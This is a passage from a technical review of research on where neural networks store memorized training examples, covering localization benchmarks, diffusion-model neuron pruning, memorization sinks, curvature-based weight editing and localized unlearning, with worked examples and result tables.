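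To see which components were reusable, Nguyen and colleagues took a one-layer model that had learned the new sequences and forgotten the old ones. They kept its attention weights but replaced its neuron block with the one from before the switch. The combined model predicted the old sequences better than chance, so the earlier neuron block held at least some of the information about them, and the later attention weights could still retrieve it.

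A simple classifier could also use the attention output to tell apart 1,000 sequences that the model had never trained on. Its accuracy was already above 80% early in training, whereas its accuracy on the neuron block's output stayed well below 50%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention identifies the sequence for the neuron block, which stores what comes next.

This division of labor fits Huang and colleagues' finding that Pythia could memorize passages with frozen attention heads. It could also explain why removing an early head can stop so many recitations, if the head helps to identify passages whose content is stored in other weights. Attention would then be a general-purpose component, even where recitation depends on it completely. The neuron blocks would hold the memorized content, but they also do much of the computation for ordinary prediction. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment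 used random digits, which a neuron block can only memorize, so it can't show how memorization and prediction share the block's weights. They propose repeating it with sequences that contain a controlled amount of structure.

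## How can a claimed storage site be checked?

The experiment with random digits suggests that one component can identify a sequence while another stores what comes next. Removing either one would stop the model from producing the sequence, so researchers can't tell them apart by ablation alone. They need other tests to check whether a proposed site holds a memorized example, ideally on models where they already know the storage site.

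### Many ways to break one answer

Usually, removing any one of many different sets of components will change a given answer. In the invented example of a cat labeled "dog", 80 neurons supported the wrong label, and removing any 20 of them erased its lead. There are about 3.5 quintillion ways to choose those 20. A search that stops at the first set that works, like Maini and colleagues' neuron search, finds only one of these sets, and that set holds no more of the exception than the others do.

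Even if removing a single neuron stops a network from producing a passage, that neuron may not store the passage. Suppose that neuron S stores the content and neuron O helps turn any content into words. The usual prompt activates S through neuron R, but a reworded prompt activates it through a different neuron. Removing R or O could then stop the network from producing the passage in response to the usual prompt, even though S stores it.

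| Neuron removed | Usual prompt | Reworded prompt | Other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (route) | fails | still works | unharmed |
| S (store) | fails | fails | unharmed |
| O (output) | fails | fails | damaged |

Testing only the usual prompt can't distinguish the three neurons. Testing other passages rules out O, and testing the reworded prompt rules out R. Huang and colleagues altered the prompts for models that seemed to have unlearned passages, and the models produced many of those passages again. A double dissociation, in which one neuron silences only passage A and another silences only passage B, wouldn't show that either neuron stores its passage, because both could be routes.

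### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two benchmarks for methods that try to find where language models store memorized text. In the first, the injection benchmark, they choose where the model will store a sentence. The 156 sentences they used define things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models were trained on older text.

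The output of a neuron block is

$$\sum_i h_i v_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its list of output weights. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% or 0.1% of its neurons at random. They trained only the output weights of these neurons until the model had memorized the sentence. A localization method then had to find the chosen neurons, and its score was its recall, the share of them that it found.

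GPT2-XL, for example, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, so 0.1% of its neurons is about 307. A method that selects 0.5% of the neurons in every layer selects 1,536 in total. If these include 230 of the 307, the method's recall is 75%. Random selection would have a recall of about 0.5%. Dankers and Titov applied the same idea to whole layers by letting training on a task with wrong labels change only two of them.

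Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

- Zeroing out switches off one neuron at a time and ranks the neurons by how much this raises the loss on the passage.
- The activation method multiplies a neuron's average activity on the passage by the size of its output weights.
- Integrated gradients raises the neurons' activity from zero to its actual level and adds up the gradients along the way.
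- Slimming, adapted from methods for shrinking (pruning) networks, gives each neuron a multiplier and trains the multipliers to keep the loss on the passage low while making them as small as possible.
- Hard concrete, also adapted from pruning, does the same but pushes each multiplier toward 0 or 1, so that a neuron is either off or fully on.

### Deleting a passage the model already knows

A sentence injected into a few random neurons may not resemble one that a model memorized in ordinary training. The second benchmark, the deletion benchmark, therefore uses passages that the models reproduce almost perfectly, 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. Nobody knows where the models store these passages. The researchers switched off the neurons that each method had selected for one passage, then compared the damage to that passage with the damage to all the others. They measured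 damage by counting how many of the next 48 tokens the model predicted correctly and how many characters it got wrong.

Researchers can check a claimed storage site by switching its neurons off. Retraining the neurons is a less reliable test because it can change the network's answer even if the answer isn't stored there, as Hase and colleagues argued in 2023.

The table shows results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model when each method selected 0.5% of the neurons per layer. The first column is for sentences injected into 0.1% of the neurons. The other two give the drop in token accuracy in percentage points.

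| Method | Injected neurons found | Drop on target passage | Drop on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zeroing out | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activation | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods did far better than random selection, and the two pruning methods did best in both tests. Chang and colleagues think this is because the pruning methods evaluate many neurons together. Zeroing out neurons one at a time would miss two neurons that can each compensate for the loss of the other.

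In this model, the activation method came third at finding injected neurons and last at deleting passages, although Chang and colleagues say that the two benchmarks rank all five methods in the same order. Training may have enlarged the output weights of the chosen neurons, which would raise their activation scores and make the injected sentences unusually easy for this method to find.

Recall was high partly because the methods selected five times as many neurons as the researchers had trained, and only about one in six of hard concrete's selections was correct. When it could select only as many as had been trained, it found 48.5% of the trained neurons. Some of the neurons it missed may not help store the sentence, because a model can memorize a sentence without using every neuron it was allowed to change. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and recall was indeed higher when they trained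 fewer neurons.

A more basic limitation is that these methods always select a fixed share of the neurons, even if the model has no particular storage site. The injection benchmark shows that a method can find a site when training was confined to one, but it can't show that ordinary training creates such sites.

### Neurons shared between passages

The deletion benchmark is more informative about ordinary training, and its results don't suggest that each passage has its own neurons. After the neurons that hard concrete selected were removed, the model could no longer predict about half of the target passage's tokens, but it also lost a tenth of the tokens in the other passages. The model may be able to predict some of the target's remaining tokens without having memorized them, as Huang and colleagues' control model could.

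The damage to other passages was greatest for related ones. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons selected for one mailing address also hurt recall of other addresses, and similar damage occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may be too imprecise to separate related passages, or that the model may really use the same neurons for them. The model may also have learned some of these passages together, since some web pages collect famous quotations from different works.

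Selecting fewer neurons doesn't necessarily make the selection more specific. In the same Pythia model, hard concrete needed 0.1% of the neurons per layer to lower accuracy on the target by 29.0 points, while integrated gradients needed 0.5% to lower it by 30.3. But the smaller selection lowered accuracy on other passages more, by 3.7 points instead of 2.1. In the other two models, the two methods were about equally specific when they lowered accuracy on the target by similar amounts. A small set may therefore consist of neurons that the model uses for many passages.

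Chang and colleagues also tested whether one layer held most of a passage. In GPT2-XL, they used the integrated gradients rankings to remove the same total number of neurons from either one layer or 47. Spreading the removals across layers erased more of the target passage, except when compared with the bottom layer, where removing neurons damaged all the memorized passages. This agrees with Dankers and Titov's finding that replacing a single layer erases few wrong labels.

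The benchmarks cover only neuron blocks, so they can't show what attention contributes. They also lack the reworded-prompt test that became central to a dispute about image generators.

### Four neurons for a copied image

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which guides each step. Normally, different starting noise gives different pictures. For some prompts, though, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces the same training image every time, or repeats its layout with small variations.

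*Finding NeMo* searched for the neurons responsible, using 500 such prompts. It looked only at the "value" neurons in the cross-attention layers, which carry the content of the text into the image network. The method, NeMo, first switches off neurons that respond far more strongly to the memorized prompt than to ordinary ones. It then switches off more neurons until different starting noise no longer gives similar results at the first denoising step. Finally, it tries switching the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those needed to prevent the copying.

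The median number of neurons left was 4 for exactly copied images and 21 for partly copied ones. For 28 of the exactly copied images, a single neuron was enough. For exact copies, switching off the selected neurons reduced the median similarity between the generated and training images from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80, so a small amount of damage to arbitrary neurons probably would not stop the copying.

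Two neurons in the first layer together accounted for 17% of the exactly copied images. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. Blocking up to 750 of the selected neurons hardly affected the quality of ordinary pictures.

These tests show that the original prompts don't trigger copying without the selected neurons. *Finding NeMo* describes these neurons as responsible for memorizing the images, but it also says that they only trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. If so, they are more like neuron R than neuron S.

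### The images return

The challenge to NeMo came from its own creators. All five of them are among the six authors of a later paper, in which Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the images were still in the model. They removed the neurons that NeMo had selected, then searched for a different embedding that would bring each image back. Starting from the original prompt's embedding $y$, they updated it 50 times by

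$$y \leftarrow y-\eta\,\nabla_y L,$$

where $L$ is the model's error in denoising the training image and $\eta$ is the step size. The search changed only the embedding and left the model's weights alone.

They did the same with Wanda, a pruning method that removes individual weights from other layers based on their size and how active their inputs are. They counted an image as copied if at least one of ten attempts closely matched it.

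| Model and pruning method | Copied with original prompts | Copied with new embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The search can itself write an image into the embedding, but Kowalczuk and colleagues found that this takes more than 500 steps for an arbitrary image. With 50 steps, the search reproduced at most 2% of images that the model had not memorized. They also fine-tuned the whole model to stop copying the memorized images, and the 50-step search then recovered only 2% of them. This second control uses the same memorized images, but its result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning specifically trained the model not to produce them from such embeddings.

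Removing NeMo's neurons had therefore not erased the images, and removing more neurons based on the new embeddings didn't either. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda did erase them, but it also badly damaged the model's other pictures.

### How much do the new embeddings show?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization isn't local at all. The first of their three reasons is that the triggers are scattered. Starting from 100 random embeddings, they found 100 triggers for the same image, all far apart. This shows that many inputs can produce the image, but they can all lead to one storage site.

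Their second reason is that internal activity varied about as much between different triggers for the same image as between prompts for different images. They measured this in the first denoising step, when the picture is still almost pure noise, so the paths from different triggers could still converge on shared components later.

Finally, NeMo and Wanda selected different weights when the researchers used different triggers. For Wanda, the overlap between two selections, measured as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either, was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's overlap was above 0.8 except in the first layer, where it was about 0.6. But NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and the researchers counted those layers as perfect agreement. For both methods, selections for the same image agreed about as much as selections for different images. This is good evidence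 that the methods fail to find a stable site for each image, though such a site could exist in parts of the network that neither method searches.

The strongest result is that the images return, so the selected neurons can't be the only place they are stored. This doesn't show whether there are redundant copies, storage is spread across the network, or there is a compact store elsewhere.

### From neurons to attention heads

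Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, returned to a local explanation. They studied the heads in the cross-attention layers, each of which contains many of the value neurons that NeMo examines. For each head, they compared the attention pattern $A^c$ produced with the prompt to the pattern $A^u$ produced without it. The score is

$$1-\cos(A^c,A^u),$$

so a head scores 0 if the prompt makes no difference to the pattern. Memorized prompts produced unusually high scores in a few heads, mostly in the first four of 16 layers.

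In each of these four layers, the researchers weakened either the three highest-scoring heads, the three lowest-scoring heads or three random heads. Copying fell most when they weakened the highest-scoring heads, moderately when they weakened random heads, and hardly at all when they weakened the lowest-scoring heads. The score therefore identifies heads that matter for the original prompts.

Lian and colleagues then used a gentler method that removes only the part of a head's output that depends on the prompt. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, applying it to three heads in each of the first four layers lowered the average similarity to the training images from 0.51 to 0.16. Applying it to the other 12 layers instead lowered the similarity to 0.22, but the pictures matched their prompts much less closely. The early layers matter more, but the later ones also contribute. The method hardly changed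 pictures from ordinary prompts.

The selected heads contained 61% of the neurons that NeMo had found, or 77% in the first four layers. Considerable overlap would occur by chance, because each layer of this model has eight heads, and three random heads would contain 37.5% of the layer's neurons. The overlap in the early layers is about twice that, which is good evidence that the two methods detect something in common.

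Both methods may locate the trigger for a memorized image, since both look for unusual responses to the prompt in the layers where the text enters. Lian and colleagues suggest that the early layers use the text to set the picture's subject and layout, which later layers refine. The heads could therefore steer the model toward a memorized image that other components store. This would fit both the overlap with NeMo's neurons and the return of the images in *Finding Dori*.

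Lian and colleagues evaluated their method with the memorized prompts themselves and don't cite *Finding Dori*. A direct test would keep the same heads suppressed and search for new embeddings that bring the images back. If the search succeeded, the heads would be only one route to the images. If it failed, every route the search could find would need those heads. The heads might then store the images, but it could also be that all the routes just pass through them.

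### Planted text without a known location

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) introduces a suite of language models that could make such tests easier to interpret. It includes pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair were trained on almost the same text, but one model's data also contained planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly chose how often each planted text appeared, from 0 to 256 times, and removed matching documents from the rest of the training data.

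Wei and colleagues demonstrate the suite on membership inference (working out whether a text was in the training data) and on unlearning, but not on localization. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* tested neuron-finding methods, including those of Chang and colleagues, on small models with planted text. But it evaluated how well the methods removed the text, and a method can do that without finding where the model stored it.

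*Hubble* can't replace the injection benchmark because its researchers controlled what the models saw but not where they stored it. But it would improve on the deletion benchmark, because the texts assigned zero copies can serve as a control. They come from the same sources as the memorized texts but were never in the training data. If removing a proposed site for one biography hurt the model's predictions on these unseen biographies as much as on that one, the site would probably handle biographies in general.

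Researchers could also use the paired models for transplants like those between Huang and colleagues' twin models, and test the transplants with both the original prompts and reworded ones. Because the two models differ by all the planted texts at once, researchers would still need to check that a successful transplant hadn't carried over the other passages too.

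## Can exceptions be removed or kept apart without harming the rule?

Because it is hard to find where a trained network stores an exception, some researchers confine exceptions to a part of the network chosen before training starts. Others train the network as usual and then try to remove the exceptions. Both approaches can remove most exceptions, but the network also loses some correct answers that few training examples support.

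### Neurons tied to single images

In Maini and colleagues' method, example-tied dropout, a fixed share of the neurons in every layer stays on for every image. These are the generalization neurons, and the rest are memorization neurons. Each training image is assigned a small set of memorization neurons, and the other memorization neurons stay off while the network trains on that image. These sets overlap because the network has far fewer neurons than training images. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorization neurons.

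Suppose a picture of a cat is labeled "dog". The generalization neurons are also active for thousands of correctly labeled cats, and training on those cats keeps pushing the neurons toward "cat". The picture's memorization neurons are active for far fewer of those cats, so the effect of the wrong label can build up in them with less to counteract it.

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 this way on three datasets with 10% of the labels wrong. The third, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers. The table shows how often the network returned the training label and how accurate it was on new images.

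| Dataset | Memorization neurons | Mislabeled images | Clean images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | on | 99.3% | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | off | 3.1% | 90.8% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | on | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | off | 0.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | on | 99.6% | 99.9% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | off | 1.4% | 95.8% | 89.6% |

Chance explains most of the wrong labels that the networks still returned. With its memorization neurons off, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 17.3% of new images. If it misclassifies the mislabeled images at the same rate and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will match the assigned label in 17.3%/9 = 1.9% of cases. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. The generalization neurons may still hold weaker traces of the wrong labels, as some of the modular addition networks did.

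The small number of active neurons doesn't explain why the method prevented the network from fitting the wrong labels. Two networks matched to the share of generalization neurons still fitted almost all of them, 99.5% with standard dropout and 99.8% with most weights removed. This comparison covers only training images. The 3.4-point gain on new CIFAR-10 images is between two states of one network, so it doesn't show that the method beats ordinary training.

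### The price in clean images

About 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had wrong labels. Switching off the memorization neurons made the network lose about 4,800 of these labels, along with about 4,100 correct answers. On MNIST, it lost 6,000 wrong labels and only about 430 correct answers, probably because digits vary less than photographs and fewer of them need memorizing.

Maini and colleagues looked at the clean images that the network no longer classified correctly. Most were ambiguous, unusual, or mislabeled in the original dataset. Losing the mislabeled images does no harm, but the unusual ones had correct labels that the network could fit only by memorizing them.

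When the memorization neurons are turned off, networks with a larger share of generalization neurons classify more clean images correctly but also return more of the wrong labels. In one series of CIFAR-10 networks, raising this share from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on clean images from 86.9% to 95.0% and the share of wrong labels returned from 2.8% to 6.9%. Extra capacity in these shared neurons therefore helps the network fit both hard clean images and mislabeled ones.

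### Repeated passages in language models

Memorization is harder to confine in language models, because a model can learn general skills from a repeated passage as well as memorize its wording. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried letting repeated passages change only the memorization neurons and all other text change only the remaining neurons.

This failed in two ways. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages, so the model predicted new text less well than an ordinary model did. Switching off the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. The two groups had adapted to each other, because each group's updates depend on the output of the whole network. For example, if the memorization neurons happen to add 0.3 to a score that should be 1, the general neurons learn to supply only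 0.7. Removing the memorization neurons then lowers the score to 0.7.

The method that worked better lets every passage change the shared neurons. Each passage also activates its own selection of other neurons, which Ghosal and colleagues call memorization sinks. The passage's ID number determines the selection, so it is the same every time the passage appears. In the main small experiment, 70% of the neurons in each layer's neuron block were shared and 30% were sinks. Each passage activated 30% of the sinks, or about 370 of the block's 4,096 neurons.

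### Why memories collect in the sinks

Training on other text gradually overwrites a memorized passage, but the sinks are active for less of that text than the shared neurons are. If a passage comes up once every 40 training steps, the shared neurons take part in all 39 steps in between, while each sink takes part in only about 12.

Ghosal and colleagues analyzed this in a simplified model with one trained layer. They derived separate bounds for the shared neurons and the sinks, but both have roughly the form

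$$\gamma\,\bigl[k(1-c)-r(N-k)\,\varepsilon c\bigr].$$

This is how much a group of neurons adds to the score of the passage's next word after $N$ steps, $k$ of them on the passage. The step size is $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ measures how similar the neurons' activity is on the passage and on other text, and $c$ is the probability that the model typically gives this word. The share of other text for which the neurons are on is $r$, which is 1 for the shared neurons and 0.3 for the sinks.

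In an invented example with $N=1{,}000$, $k=25$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $c=0.05$, the bracket is −0.6 for the shared neurons and 16.4 for the sinks, so only the sinks hold the passage. But with $c=0.01$ it is 19.9 and 23.3, so the shared neurons hold nearly as much of the passage as the sinks do. Protection from overwriting is therefore enough to keep the passage out of the shared neurons only if other text overwrites it strongly.

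It may also help that once the sinks predict a passage well, its loss is small, so training on it changes the shared neurons only slightly. This would explain why the model, tested with its sinks removed, began to predict the repeated passages less well late in training. The shared neurons seem to have memorized part of these passages early on and then lost some of it.

### How well the sinks work

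In the small experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a 344-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The training data included 100 stories repeated 128 times each and another 20,000 that appeared once. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. After they removed the sinks, the loss on these stories was about two thirds as high as for a model that had not memorized them, so much of the memorization was gone, but not all. On new stories, the model with the sinks removed did about as well as the ordinary one and better than a model trained without the repeated stories.

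They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens. Most of this was web text, but it included 5,000 children's stories, which the models saw repeatedly. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on these stories and on new ones. The models predicted new stories at least about as well as models that had seen each story only once.

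The method depends on giving every copy of a passage the same ID. In the larger experiments, the researchers computed the ID from the document's tokens, so exact copies got the same one. A copy with one changed word would normally get a different ID and activate different sinks. In the small experiment, the method still worked when 10% of repetitions had inconsistent IDs, but it worked much worse at 50%. Web text contains many near-copies, so this could be a serious weakness.

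Ghosal and colleagues measured loss but did not try to recover the passages with altered prompts, a test that Huang and colleagues had applied to other unlearning methods.

### Why confinement is weak evidence about ordinary networks

A network whose exceptions are confined to particular neurons has an easier task than an ordinary one. The training program switches on the neurons tied to the mislabeled cat, so they can push the output toward "dog" without detecting anything specific to that picture. An ordinary network gets no such signal, so it may recognize the picture using features it also uses for other cats. Successful confinement shows that a network can hold the rule and its exceptions in different neurons, but ordinary training may never separate them this way.

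Ghosal and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way on the same stories. They then used two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had compared, hard concrete and integrated gradients, to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated stories. Neither method could remove the stories without making the model worse at predicting new text. Random strings of tokens attached to stories were easier to remove, and integrated gradients removed them with little harm. Memorized text that resembles the rest of the training data therefore seems harder to separate from the model's general ability, though better search methods might still separate the two.

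Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a two-layer linear network under certain assumptions, that gradient descent won't store a memorized passage only in directions that no other text uses. In this setting, training finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and shifting many existing directions a little adds less to that sum than building a new direction for the whole correction.

The theorem rules out only perfect separation, so a network could still keep the rule and its exceptions nearly separate. In the worked example with 100 labels, the exception also weakened the shared feature slightly, but deleting the exception's private term restored the rule's answer.

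### Sharp and flat directions

To remove exceptions from a trained network, researchers need to know which weights store the exceptions. To use the frequency filter for modular addition, they had to know that the rule consisted of waves. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used loss curvature, which can be measured without knowing the form of the rule.

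After training, moving the weights a short distance $\delta$ in some direction usually raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. Even a small change raises the loss noticeably in a sharp direction, where $h$ is large, but the weights can move a long way in a flat direction, where $h$ is small, with little effect.

Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because a slight change to the relevant weights spoils the memorized answer. Merullo and colleagues point out that the pattern reverses when the loss is averaged over many examples. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, so its average curvature is also 1. Another direction has a curvature of 50 for one memorized example and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.05, so it looks 20 times flatter than the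 shared direction.

Computing all the curvatures exactly is impossible for large models. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, and a table of how every pair of them affects the loss would have about two quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

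Here $a$ is the list of inputs to the matrix, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a sample of data. $A$ shows which input patterns are common and strong, and $G$ shows which output patterns affect the loss. Let $v_j$ be the main input patterns, with strengths $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ the main output patterns, with strengths $\lambda_i$. Each pair $(v_j, u_i)$ defines a weight direction that turns input pattern $v_j$ into output pattern $u_i$. The curvature of the loss along this direction is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

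The edit writes the weight matrix as a sum of these directions, keeps those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. For example, if the output strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 3 and 1, the four curvatures are their products, 12, 4, 3 and 1. Keeping 60% of the total of 20 means keeping only the first direction.

### What deleting the flat directions removes

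Merullo and colleagues edited the neuron blocks in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer language model, and kept 60% of the curvature. They tested the edited model on passages from its training text, using 64-token prompts and 48-token continuations, and on the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. They also tried an edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps the directions that contribute most to the weight matrix and ignores the data.

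| | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on passages like those in the first column, which explains why it did so much worse on the quotations. The curvature and SVD edits both generalized better, so curvature may not be essential to the result in this model. In a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit had a clearer lead on the quotations (27.7% recited, against 39.6%). All the edits made the model worse at predicting other text. The curvature edit uses no memorized passages, but the researchers needed some to choose the layers and the share of curvature to keep.

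The evidence is stronger for images, where a mislabeled example has a true label that the edited model can recover. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, then edited its first and last layers. After the edit, the model gave the wrong training label for 3.5% of the mislabeled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Unspecific damage would be unlikely to improve accuracy on new images this much, though it might change the labels the model gives to mislabeled images, which often have thin margins. The SVD edit removed as many wrong labels but restored fewer true ones (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

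The same kind of network, trained without wrong labels, reached 77.2% accuracy on new images, so the edit restored less than half of the accuracy lost to label noise.

Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed the memorized data, and they expect that it may resurface after further training or other changes to the model. When they altered the prompts as Huang and colleagues had, the edited language model recited 13.3 tokens on average before its first mistake, compared with 6.6 for the original prompts. The edited layers are also fairly late in the model, so deleting directions there could keep the model from outputting a passage that earlier layers still store.

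### The unequal cost of the edit

Deleting flat directions affected some abilities much more than others. The table shows how much of its original accuracy OLMo-2 7B kept on selected tests.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

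The edited model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7% on one set of word problems. In an example about sheep in three cities, it wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added these up to 220 instead of 260. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on problems with true and false statements.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or that it may calculate with precise directions that it uses for little else. The edit can't distinguish these cases, because a direction can look flat either when it serves a single example or when few examples in the sample need its rule. In the earlier invented example, suppose that ten of the 1,000 examples use an arithmetic rule, in a direction whose curvature is 1 for each of them. Its average curvature is 0.01, lower than the 0.05 of the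 direction that serves one memorized example, so the edit would delete the rule first. Measuring curvature on text with much more arithmetic would show whether the rarity of arithmetic in the sample explains the loss.

The pattern was similar for facts. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives, the rarest kind tested, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. The researchers ranked the kinds of fact by an indirect measure of frequency taken from an older model, so the order is approximate, but the difference between the most common and rarest kinds is large.

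### Choosing which weights to retrain

When the examples to remove are already known, machine unlearning tries to make the network behave as if it had never trained on them, without retraining it from scratch. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether theories about where networks store examples can help with unlearning.

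Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose 5,000 correctly labeled images from two classes for it to forget. They then reset some of the weights and retrained those weights on the other images. The goal was to match a network trained from scratch without the 5,000 images. Such a network still classifies many of those images correctly, because most are ordinary pictures.

The result depended on which weights they reset:

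- Resetting the last layers barely made the network forget the images unless they reset nearly everything.
- Resetting the first layers made it forget, but it also became less accurate on new images.
- Resetting the channels found by Maini and colleagues' neuron search did not make it forget enough. The search stops as soon as an answer changes, so it selects few channels.
- Resetting the individual weights with the largest gradients worked about as well as resetting the first layers and did less damage.

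Their own method also selects whole channels. It multiplies each weight by its gradient on the images to be forgotten, then ranks the channels by the average of their largest scores. After they reset and retrained 30% of the weights this way, the network's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the goal on the forgotten images, but still 2.2 points too low on new images.

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also ran a control that the original neuron search lacked, in which they reset the same number of channels in each layer but chose them at random. Resetting the channels from the neuron search left accuracy on the forgotten images 13.3 points above the goal, compared with 18.6 for random channels. For their own method, the figures were 2.9 and 8.6. Both methods therefore select channels that matter more than random ones.

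These channels don't necessarily store the particular images. When the images to be forgotten came from all ten classes, ranking the channels by their importance for the whole training set worked almost as well as ranking them by their importance for those images. Accuracy on the forgotten images was 1.7 points from the goal, compared with 0.7. Ranking by the forgotten images had a larger advantage when they all came from two classes, but it may then have found channels that recognize those classes. The researchers say that finding memorized examples and unlearning them may be separate problems.

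### Rare but correct answers

A mislabeled picture and a rare but correctly labeled one pose the same problem for a network, because no other example supports the label. A method that removes one will therefore tend to remove the other. Example-tied dropout reduced accuracy on unusual photographs, the curvature edit reduced it on the names of chief executives, and Becker and colleagues' penalty on memorization reduced it on classes with few images.

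Ghosal and colleagues didn't test rare cases individually. Their models kept what they had learned about children's stories, a small part of the training text, but thousands of stories supported that knowledge. A fact that appears in only one repeated document may be stored in that document's sinks and lost when those sinks are removed.

Unlearning avoids some of this harm, because someone chooses which examples the model should forget and can keep the rare, correct ones. But if the model must forget a rare example, even retraining from scratch without it loses whatever the model could learn only from that example.

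The loss of unusual photographs can go unnoticed in a network's overall accuracy. When Maini and colleagues switched off the memorization neurons, accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images rose, because the benefit of removing thousands of wrong labels outweighed that loss. In a dataset with few wrong labels, the loss could outweigh the benefit, as it did when Becker and colleagues' penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

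Keeping the memorization neurons of the rare, correctly labeled images wouldn't help the network classify new pictures of the same kind, which is the reason to memorize rare examples, because those neurons are on only for their assigned training images. Someone would have to look through the roughly 9,000 training images that the CIFAR-10 network no longer fits, correct the wrong labels, and train a new network in which the rare images can change the shared neurons.
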